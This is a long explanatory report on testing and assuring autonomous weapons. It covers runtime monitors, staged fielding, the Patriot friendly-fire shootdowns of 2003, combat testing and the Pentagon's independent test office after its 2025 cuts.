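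The monitor can also be small enough to verify by mathematical proof. *Computing on the Fly* is one of several recent works to list such monitoring as a complement to tests before deployment. NASA engineers have flown drones with monitors that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite-navigation signal. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) reports that a software tool proved that the monitors' code matched its specification, while randomised tests gave evidence that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory. These monitors only raised alerts, so engineers would need further evidence for the switch and fallback controller in a system that also took control.

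A proof of this kind depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. If a following sea cuts the drone boat's braking from 1 metre per second squared to 0.8, the boat needs 250 metres to stop instead of 200. It stops 30 to 50 metres outside the zone even though the monitor's code is correct. Engineers can allow for the worst sea they expect, but the boat can then patrol less of its zone.

An enemy can also attack the monitor's inputs. *Computing on the Fly* (2026) notes that geographic boundaries are vulnerable to spoofing, the transmission of false satellite-navigation signals. A spoofed boat could leave the zone while its monitor still showed it in the middle. The monitor could fall back on inertial navigation, which works out position from the boat's own movements, but Search gives a drift of at least 0.8 nautical miles an hour for aircraft equipment. With similar equipment, the error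 e in the formula would grow from 10 metres to about 1.5 kilometres within an hour. An enemy could also stop every boat in the strait by sending false positions that place them at the boundary.

### What a simple monitor cannot judge

Most runtime limits protect a vehicle from crashing or straying. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier work deals mainly with collisions, the edges of the drivable area and whether a manoeuvre is possible. Engineers can define all three using distance, speed and time, which sensors measure.

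They cannot define a lawful target that way. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and on fighters who have surrendered, as well as attacks that can be expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. To enforce just the first rule, a monitor would have to tell a fishing skiff from an attack craft, which is the same task that is difficult for the boat's classifier. A simpler monitor would be worse at it, and an equally complex one would be as hard to verify as the classifier. A monitor trained on the same pictures as the classifier would probably make the same mistakes.

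The other rules are even harder. An attack craft whose crew has surrendered looks much like one whose crew has stopped to reload. No sensor can measure military advantage, which depends on the commander's plan and what else is happening in the strait.

A runtime limit can enforce rules that stand in for a legal judgement. It can lock the gun outside a marked zone, after a set hour, near a listed harbour, or until an officer has approved the shot. A zone that leaves out the fishing grounds may prevent more wrongful attacks than a better classifier would. But the limit shows only that the boat did not fire outside the zone, so whoever drew the zone is still answerable for what the boat may attack inside it.

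### Training a weapon like a surgeon

If no monitor can check the boat's decision to fire, the navy needs another way to find out how well the boat decides. Porter and colleagues consider systems that do several different jobs, could seriously harm people and are too complicated to simulate credibly. Their example is a robot that replaces a neurosurgeon. A simulator could not fully replace real operations, because brains differ and millimetres matter in surgery, but nobody would let an unproven robot operate alone.

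Hospitals already have this problem with new medical residents, who start with low-risk work while an experienced doctor watches. The doctor may ask what a resident would do in a harder case, without letting the resident do it. As the resident's answers and work prove sound, the hospital allows the resident to do more with less supervision.

Porter and colleagues would treat weapons in much the same way. The developer trains the system for all its jobs, and testers certify only the least risky of the useful ones. An autonomous fighter might enter service for reconnaissance alone. On each mission it would also record a "shadow" decision, meaning what it would have done if it had been allowed to use its other functions. Evaluators would study those records before letting it use electronic attack, such as jamming, against enemy equipment, and at first a person would have to approve each attack.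 For the drone boat, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the boat may do | What evaluators examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patrol and report, with the gun locked | Shadow decisions to fire |
| 2 | Propose targets, with an officer approving each shot | Proposals that officers rejected, and planted errors that they missed |
| 3 | Attack one model of craft in one zone without approval of each shot | Every engagement, and every encounter in which it held fire |

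The proposal depends on records that people cannot make themselves, because an observer might write down "small boat, dusk, light swell" for two encounters that produced quite different camera images. Porter and colleagues want the system to log its own inputs, its final decisions and the steps in between. If the drone boat would have fired on a skiff, the log could show whether the classifier misclassified the image or the tracking software confused two vessels. Investigators could use the same log after an accident.

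Such logs are also valuable to an enemy, who might read them to work out how the boat makes decisions or alter them to corrupt its next round of training. Porter and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon write secure recording into a system's requirements from the start, and obtain rights to the data and the decision software. Without those rights, a supplier's trade secrets can prevent testers from understanding records they already hold.

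### When to promote the boat

Under the proposal, the first function has to pass formal operational testing. Before promotion, the next function must exist in the form troops would use, and its shadow decisions must show that it is competent enough to try under supervision. It then has to perform well under supervision before the supervisor steps back. If engineers change software that affects a certified function, testers have to check that function again. Porter and colleagues do not set a general pass mark, so each programme would need its own. The Department of Defense guidebook similarly describes certification task by task and calls for clear measures such as accuracy and time to completion.

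Shadow decisions can supply evidence quickly. A boat that meets 200 fishing vessels a day would record 3,000 encounters in 15 days. If it never chose to fire, that would be enough to support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000. The encounters would be with real skiffs in the strait, many of them without transponders, which the trials off California lacked.

The navy should still read such a record cautiously. Somebody has to establish what each vessel was, and an officer watching a grainy picture may make the same mistake as the boat. If failures cluster on days with a certain light, 15 clean days rule out only a rate of bad days above 18 percent. If the boat meets no attackers in that fortnight, the record will show almost nothing about whether it would have stopped one. Enemy crews may also behave differently towards a boat whose gun they believe to be locked.

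Developers may also be tempted to retrain the system on these records, which are ideal for that purpose. Porter and colleagues advise against weapons that keep learning during operations, and prefer to collect new experience, retrain in batches and test the result. That is sensible, but evaluators must then test the new version on recordings that the developers have not used.

### Pressure to skip a stage

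A navy under attack may not be able to wait another week for the next function, whereas a hospital can usually make a resident wait another year. This form of staged fielding also makes it unusually easy to release a function early. In an ordinary upgrade, the next function is still unfinished, so a commander can't have it ahead of schedule. Here it is already on board, complete but locked, and a commander who is losing ships needs only permission to unlock it. The Pentagon has already told commanders of counter-drone units to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

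The commander may be right. If attack craft are sinking ferries, a boat that has passed stage 1 could save more people than it endangers, even if nobody has supervised its shooting. A rule with no exceptions would probably be abandoned in the first emergency. Similarly, a hospital with too few surgeons after an earthquake would ask its residents to do more.

A hospital resident who is promoted too early endangers one patient at a time, but a hundred boats with the same software can make the same mistake on the same evening. The decision to skip a stage therefore should not rest with the officer who needs the boats most. The navy could require a second approval from outside the strait, limit the early release to a few boats for a few days, and keep the recorders running. It could also decide in peacetime what minimum record would justify an early release. Encounters accumulate quickly in war,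 so a commander may be able to shorten a stage without skipping it.

### One assurance case

Simulation, runtime limits and staged fielding support different parts of a claim. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends breaking the main claim of an assurance case into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. The navy might claim that for the next 60 days the drone boat can safely propose targets in a marked zone, with an officer approving each shot. That claim depends on at least three others.

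The boat has to stay inside the zone, and the navy can support this with the proof of the monitor's code, sea trials of the stopping distance and measurements of position error under jamming. The boat must also rarely propose a fishing vessel as a target. The best evidence for this is the shadow decisions from the strait. They cover only a fortnight in summer, but simulation can extend them to winter fog if the simulator first reproduces the summer results. Finally, officers have to reject most of the remaining wrong proposals, which the navy can test in virtual trials with planted errors.

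Multiplying the boat's error rate by the rate at which officers miss planted errors understates the chance of a wrongful attack if officers miss the boat's real errors more often than planted ones. Suppose the boat wrongly proposes attacking one fishing vessel in 1,000, and officers miss one planted error in ten. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of one in 10,000 encounters. But a blurred picture that misled the classifier may also mislead the officer, and if officers approve half of these wrong proposals, the chance is one in 2,000.

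One false assumption can also weaken several parts of the case at once. The monitor uses satellite navigation to keep the boat in its zone, and evaluators may use the same signal to match each recorded skiff with a known vessel. Successful spoofing would undermine both. According to the guidebook, overall confidence in an assurance case is difficult to calculate, but a reviewer can still check which claims would fail if each assumption were false.

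The navy will have no evidence for some of its assumptions. The enemy's crews will have watched the boat for the full 60 days, and neither the simulator nor the shadow record can show what they will have learned. The case should state that gap and name the officer who accepted it.

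## What combat reveals that tests did not settle

Some of the assumptions behind a weapon's approval turn out to be wrong in combat, and investigators can then check whether the problems had appeared in earlier tests. The best-documented example is the Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing all three people on board. Much of what went wrong had already appeared in tests and exercises.

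### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van in which a small crew watches a display. The radar produces tracks, which are records of where each object is and how it is moving. Software classifies each track by the object's speed, path and response to IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The classes include tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range missiles that fly in an arc, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars such as Patriot's own.

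In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until a crew member authorises the launch. In automatic mode it fires unless somebody stops it, so it meets the current American definition of an autonomous weapon system. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a 1970s American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when the Army would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot works much lower, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use.

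When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle each step. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Scott McCarthy (2013) describes the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad because the software had to recognise many types from around the world, and the descending Tornado matched them. The battery received no reply to its encrypted IFF query. The board thought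 the most likely reason was a power failure in the aircraft's equipment, which the cockpit might not have displayed.

The battery had little else to check the track against. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of air traffic. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley has put it at less than ten seconds. The crew fired in self-defence, and both airmen died. The software might have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, but they had been trained to engage early and trust the system, and their training had not covered false alarms.

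In another incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot had mistaken for an enemy missile site.

After the loss of the Tornado, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby, which let the software stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley explains how this precaution failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing its 30-year-old pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

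An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

### What the inquiries found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and the panel counted eight clear successes and one probable success. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that crews did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land.

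The panel found three shortfalls behind the friendly fire. Encrypted IFF worked very poorly. The services' air-defence systems did not share information reliably, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was also better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The panel recommended giving operators more control.

British and American investigators gave different weight to the causes of the Tornado's loss. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the aircraft's transponder for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The UK Ministry of Defence summary of the British inquiry lists those rules among the contributing factors, along with the classification criteria, the crew's training and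 the battery's isolation. A minister also told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Hansard, 2004). The British account is more useful for preventing a repeat, because rules of engagement can be unsafe even when a crew follows them.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion, or 18 percent, destroyed friendly aircraft. This figure alarmed the Army most. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.

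### A small error rate among 41,000 flights

Patriot may have correctly identified almost every friendly flight, even though its 18 percent rate of friendly fire suggests that it was bad at telling friends from enemies. In the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties.

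The number of wrong alarms depends on how many friendly aircraft there are as well as on how accurate the system is. Suppose that F friendly flights each have a probability f of triggering a wrong alarm, and that E enemy missiles each have a probability d of triggering a correct one. The expected numbers of wrong and correct alarms are then fF and dE, and the share of alarms that are wrong is about

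fF / (fF + dE)

The table uses 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles, and assumes that the system detects every missile.

| Chance of a wrong alarm per friendly flight | Expected wrong alarms | Share of all alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4% |

A system that was right about 999 friendly flights in 1,000 would therefore have produced more than four wrong alarms for every correct one. In the kind of attack Patriot's automatic mode was designed for, wrong alarms would make up a much smaller share of all alarms. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, two wrong alarms would have been 0.2 percent of the total.

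Testers would have found it very hard to show by testing alone that the error rate was low enough. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 20,500 friendly flights is mistakenly engaged, they would need about 61,400 flights without a wrong engagement, 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew in the war.

The calculation is only approximate. Many flights never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. The Defense Science Board thought that the region's batteries, about 60 in all, could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The false track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 came from interference, so such errors need not increase in proportion to the number of flights. Counting shootdowns also leaves out wrong classifications that did not lead to a launch. Riggs (2004), a reporter who had accompanied a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly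 aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles.

A second check can remove most wrong alarms if it does not fail for the same reason as the first. If an independent check caught nine in ten wrong alarms, the 4.1 in the table would fall to about 0.4. In the Tornado's case, the checks overlapped because the software treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of an anti-radiation missile, and the same missing reply was the crew's main evidence that the track was hostile.

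### What the Army knew before the war

Hawley's team reviewed some 20 years of Army test reports and human-factors assessments. Hawley reports that operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's automatic engagement software could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully correct this in later versions, and no warning reached the crews' training or procedures. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested whether they could. Many training exercises had also exposed the weakness of identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

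Many people knew about the problems. Hawley says that the main contractor and the Army's development offices, testers and human-factors specialists all overlooked or played down the crews' difficulties. They usually described these as training problems that could be fixed later, but most were never fixed.

Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He recalls a member of the Army's investigating team later telling him that the paper "predicted everything that happened", though he has an interest in having been right. But his 2007 review also criticizes his own profession, which makes it more credible. He found that the human-factors specialists had kept using methods meant for manually operated weapons, and that their reports never discussed whether crews could still supervise the system effectively.

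Part of the reason for the inaction was administrative. When an Army test reveals an equipment fault, the programme manager must produce a plan to correct it, and the evaluator monitors progress. Other commands are responsible for faults in training, and the Army's independent evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a plan from them. If a tester reported that crews were not catching errors, therefore, no one was required to respond.

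The Army's main failure was not acting on test results. It already had enough evidence to correct the software and IFF, or at least to warn crews about them. Poor training made the faults more dangerous because it taught crews to trust classifications that testers knew could be wrong. The testing was also inadequate because nobody had measured how well crews could detect a misclassification. But no test before the war could have covered the standby arrangement that contributed to the second shootdown, because units had adopted it less than two weeks earlier.

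### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The rule prevented further mistakes but would have left too little time to stop many ballistic missiles. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to engage.

A more lasting change was a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents Patriot from engaging a track until an operator consents. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes this improvement but reports that reform of crew training had stalled. It quotes J. Michael Gilmore, then head of the Pentagon's operational test office, who found that Patriot needed more expert operators than the Army's training standard produced.

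The Army also tested new software meant to correct many of the problems of 2003. Soldiers arrived poorly trained, testers rewrote events to work around their weaknesses, and friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq still occurred too often. Hawley's team nevertheless came under "enormous pressure" to support releasing the software, on the promise that somebody would fix the problems later.

Giving people more control does not by itself prevent misidentification. Kahn and colleagues contrast Patriot with the navy's Aegis, whose crews make more of the decisions. In 1988 the Aegis system on the cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported it as a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

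In December 2024 another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second, as Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) recounts. Almost a year later, the navy released summaries of its findings on this incident and on the loss of two other jets, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

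### The case for combat as a test

The Patriot shootdowns are also an argument for learning from combat. Only an unusually imaginative tester would have combined a silent transponder, missing radio equipment and a descent that resembled a missile's. A war also produces far more encounters than any trial. If a weapon will face such conditions anyway, its owners should learn all they can from them.

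The Pentagon wants to make combat testing a regular part of how it buys autonomous systems. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Agincourt in September 2026, he said the Pentagon would test these systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat to learn which to expand, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Operators, engineers and companies would work together in short cycles, and front-line units would have more say over purchases.

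The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", because commanders must be able to use them in combat. MeriTalk notes that their letter gives no start date for operational testing. The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* quotes them describing operational units as "incubators" and promising that urgency will not excuse imprecision. The approach guards against the danger that a drone passes a carefully arranged demonstration and then fails when soldiers need it.

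Hegseth's main example is Ukraine. In MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he concludes that an armed force needs a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" more than it needs any particular drone. Both sides in the war keep changing their drones and jammers, and front-line units soon learn whether a change has worked. Suppose a unit flies 50 attack drones a day and 30 normally hit their targets. If a new jammer cuts the hits to 10, the unit knows by evening and can try another radio frequency the next morning. A test range could hardly match that speed, and it would not have the enemy's new jammer.

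This works because misses are common and the operator usually notices them. Attacks on the wrong people are rarer, and the operator may mistake them for successful attacks.

### Drone boats and other systems in 2025 and 2026

Exercises have exposed failures too. In *Pentagon Chief*, decensorednews quotes TechCrunch's summary of a Wall Street Journal report about products from Anduril, an American weapons company. In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats failed during a navy exercise off California, and sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life. That summer, a mechanical fault damaged the engine of Fury, the company's uncrewed fighter, during a ground test. In August, a trial of its Anvil counter-drone system started a fire that burned 22 acres in Oregon.

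This account is third-hand, though the Journal based its report on documents it reviewed. Trials are supposed to find faults, so failing one is not in itself a reason to cancel a system. The boats are the most worrying case because so many failed in one exercise, which could mean they share a software fault.

The next summer's results were better. In July 2026 the US Navy held its first live-fire exercise with a drone boat (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). The boat carried an explosive warhead into the side of a decommissioned assault ship and left a large hole at the waterline, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). Several days earlier, American forces had used a larger drone boat, made by Saronic, in an attack at Bandar Abbas in Iran. The Maritime Executive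 calls this the first American "combat test" of such a boat as a one-way weapon.

Saronic's co-founder, Rob Lehman, said that autonomous systems were now seen as "real credible capabilities", as quoted in defenseacquisition's *Headlines*. He hoped this would help get more of them to the armed forces. The attack is some evidence of their capability, because a real enemy was trying to protect the port. But one success in one trial rules out only failure rates above 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The exercise was also an easier test than combat, because the target was an empty hulk that could not shoot back.

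### What a combat record leaves out

Patriot's history shows that combat experience can make a weapon more dangerous. After 1991 the Army took Patriot's apparent success against Scuds as a reason to trust its automatic mode, although scientists disputed how many missiles it had stopped. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from that war that classification errors caused close calls with friendly aircraft. No aircraft was lost, so Patriot's safety record looked good. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less.

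Choosing whichever systems do best in combat also favours lucky ones. If the Pentagon tries ten kinds of drone on ten missions each, and every kind has a true success rate of 50 percent, there is a 43 percent chance that at least one will succeed eight or more times and look far better than it is. Commanders may also send a new drone on easier missions than an old one. To correct for both problems, evaluators need a record of every mission, including the weather and the defences, and should judge the apparent winner on new missions before the Pentagon buys thousands.

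Wrong engagements are particularly likely to be missing from the record. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* describes conflicting reports about whether Iraqi or friendly fire brought down White's F/A-18. Investigators knew whose aircraft it was and could question the Patriot crews, but the findings took more than 20 months to be released, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

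If the navy's drone boat mistakenly sank a fishing skiff, no military unit would report the crew missing, and the boat's log might show only that it had destroyed an attack craft. If the boat made 1,000 attacks, ten of them on fishing crews, and investigators discovered only one of the ten, the official error rate would be one in 1,000 when the true rate was one in 100. If nobody investigated, the official rate would be even lower.

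Even a complete combat record shows only how a system performed against a particular enemy. The Iraqi missiles of 2003 were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, though their short range made them harder to intercept in other ways. Success against nine of them is weak evidence that the same system would stop faster missiles with decoys. Similarly, a drone that works against Russian jammers over Ukrainian fields may do badly against Chinese jammers over hundreds of miles of ocean.

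Using combat as a test also raises an ethical objection. The fishermen in the strait are exposed to the risk of an unproven weapon without the consent a hospital must get before trying an experimental treatment on a patient. If a new weapon has outperformed its predecessor in trials, the possibility that it will save lives is a good reason to use it despite remaining doubts. But that possibility does not justify leaving questions for combat that a test range could answer, or ignoring the answers, as the Army did with Patriot.

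## The Pentagon's independent test office

Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office to keep the services from quietly overlooking bad test results. The Army still did so with Patriot, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, almost 20 years after the office was created. The office can report bad results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, but it cannot make a service fix the problems.

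### From jammed rifles to a cancelled gun

Before 1983 the services largely judged their own weapons. In Vietnam, soldiers and marines died with jammed M16 rifles, although the problem was known before the rifles reached them. An August 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), lists the M16 and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun among the scandals that led to the independent test office, which the Senate approved by 91 votes to 5. In 1986 Congress added live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle or aircraft to see whether it and its crew would survive. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier.

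The Sergeant York gun gave the office an early chance to influence a programme. It had two radar-guided cannon on a tank chassis and was meant to protect armoured columns from aircraft and helicopters. The Army was already buying it when soldiers tried it in mock battles in 1985. John Krings, the office's first director, who did not work for the Army, judged that the gun did not protect friendly forces adequately and was out of action too often. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had Krings's assessment when he cancelled the gun that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

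### What the office can block

The President appoints the director, who must be a civilian, and the Senate confirms the appointment. The director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, and has a legal right to the Pentagon's test data. The services' own operational test agencies, such as the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, run most trials and write the first evaluations. The office approves each test plan, checks how the service carried it out and writes a separate evaluation.

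It does this for programmes on its oversight list. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) explains that a system can be listed because it is expensive enough to count as a major programme, because Congress or the Pentagon takes a strong interest in it, or because it provides a critical capability in combat. If the navy's drone boat were on the list, the navy would have to submit an overall test strategy and then a detailed plan for each operational test. DOT&E staff would check whether the plan included realistic threats, typical crews, boats like those the navy plans to field and properly validated simulations.

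A manufacturer normally builds a small first batch for testing before starting full production. For major programmes, the law ties the office's powers to these two steps.

| Decision | What the office can do |
|---|---|
| Start operational testing of a major programme | Block it by refusing to approve the test plan |
| Move a major programme into full production | Delay it, because the decision must wait until the office has reported and Congress has the report |
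| Go into full production after a bad report | Report only |
| Send early models to troops before testing ends | Report only |
| Buy or field a system that is not on the list | No regular role |

A report therefore meets the legal requirement even if its findings are damning. The Secretary can order a thousand boats the day after reading that the design fails against jamming.

The office seldom uses its power to refuse. In fiscal 2025 it approved 28 test strategies and 87 test plans, and rejected one of each because the programmes had not set aside enough resources to validate their simulations. It often attached conditions to its approvals, such as testing every intended capability. Refusals may be rare because a service that expects one has a reason to improve its plan first.

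In its reports, the office judges whether a system can do its mission (effectiveness), whether troops can keep it working and use it safely (suitability), and whether it can withstand attack (survivability).

| Judgement | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

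The 2025 figures cover too few systems to show a trend. If the true rate were still 53 percent, a group of 11 would contain four or fewer effective systems about one time in five. The nine-year record is more informative. About half the systems fell short on effectiveness, and about half on suitability, after their developers had already tested them.

The office can also report that it doesn't yet have enough data to judge a system. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026), the office found that tests of the Army's Dark Eagle hypersonic missile had not shown whether it would work in combat. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations in fiscal 2025, the office lacked the data for at least one of its main judgements.

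The office cannot order repairs, so its influence depends on who reads its reports. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Joe Biden, called the office "the hammer" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). He said the press covers its annual report and Congress then pays attention, whereas the Air Force's own testers may lack the clout to get a fault fixed.

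### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that he considered redundant or that the law did not require. He cut it to 30 civilian employees, 15 military staff and one senior executive, and gave it seven days to stop using contractors. Between 100 and 200 contractors had worked for it, many at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

GAO's review *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, examined the effects. By its count, authorised civilian posts were cut deeply and then partly restored.

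| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Cyber and space recovered most, while land warfare still had only about a quarter of its posts. Military Times (2026) adds that the office closed a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, and that staff described a lack of expertise in electronic warfare. Both losses matter for drones, which depend on new software and must cope with jamming.

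Other accounts start from 94 or 126 instead of 89. The 94 comes from press reports of Hegseth's order and appears to count everyone then on the staff, both military and civilian. It fell to 46, a cut of 51 percent. The 126, which Warren's letter takes from GAO's briefing slides, counts authorised civilian posts. It fell to 30, a cut of 76 percent. GAO's breakdown by area also counts authorised civilian posts but adds up to only 89, which makes the cut 66 percent. The larger figure may include vacant posts or posts outside those areas, but this is a guess. The number 45 also refers to two different counts: the 30 civilians and 15 military staff who remained after the order, and the civilian posts in January 2026.

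The office's oversight list also shrank. GAO counted between 237 and 266 programmes a year from 2021 to 2024, then a drop from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The drop overstates the loss of oversight, because some programmes had finished testing, some had ended and the office had merged others into single entries. The office also decided that some no longer needed its attention. It owes its existence partly to the M16 rifle, yet Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that the Army's new rifle stayed on the August 2025 list for live-fire testing only.

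The shorter list did not make up for the smaller staff. In the four areas that cover particular kinds of weapon (air, naval, space and land), there were about four listed programmes per civilian post before the cuts, ten just after them and six in January 2026. These ratios are crude, since a bomber takes more work than a truck, and they leave out the lost contractors. But they are consistent with staff telling GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in unfamiliar fields.

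The Institute for Defense Analyses kept the central store of test data, and when its contract stopped, the test office's staff could not use the store for about two months. They also had less room in secure facilities to read classified material. The office lost its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly with two-star generals, and replaced them with lower-ranking staff, so an official who tells an admiral that a test plan is inadequate is now several grades below the admiral.

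GAO concluded that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify an example. One would be hard to find so soon without the evaluation that would have revealed the fault.

### Rapid programmes and autonomous weapons

The gap is widest in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for building prototypes and fielding weapons. As of February 2026, the office's list included 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programmes. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The office's staff told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO did not report that any service had done so, but it asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes.

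Nobody appears to have published the share of autonomous systems that the office covers. Its latest annual report has nearly 90 entries on particular programmes, of which only three are recognisable from their titles as uncrewed aircraft: the MQ-25 tanker, the MQ-4C surveillance aircraft and a family of small drones that the Army launches from the air. This count gives only a rough indication of the office's coverage, because an uncrewed aircraft is not necessarily autonomous and some of the missiles in the report may have autonomous functions.

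The Pentagon is fielding uncrewed systems quickly. According to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026), it sent more than 1,300 attack drones, over 100 uncrewed vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to its Middle East command in 2026. Many such systems are too cheap to reach the list on cost alone. Cost is a reasonable guide to how much money a failure would waste, but not to how many people it might kill. A $200,000 boat that picks its own targets could do more harm than a billion-dollar payroll system. The director could list the boat as a critical capability, but with so few staff, each addition leaves them less time for other work.

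### Twenty-five years of reports behind a login

On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. The Pentagon's stated reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

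Critics replied that this is illegal. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group, cites one law that requires an unclassified version of the annual report, free of other controls, and another that requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a public website. Warren also accused Henninger of going back on a promise. At her 2025 confirmation hearing, Henninger had agreed to inform the public about weapons problems "to the maximum extent possible".

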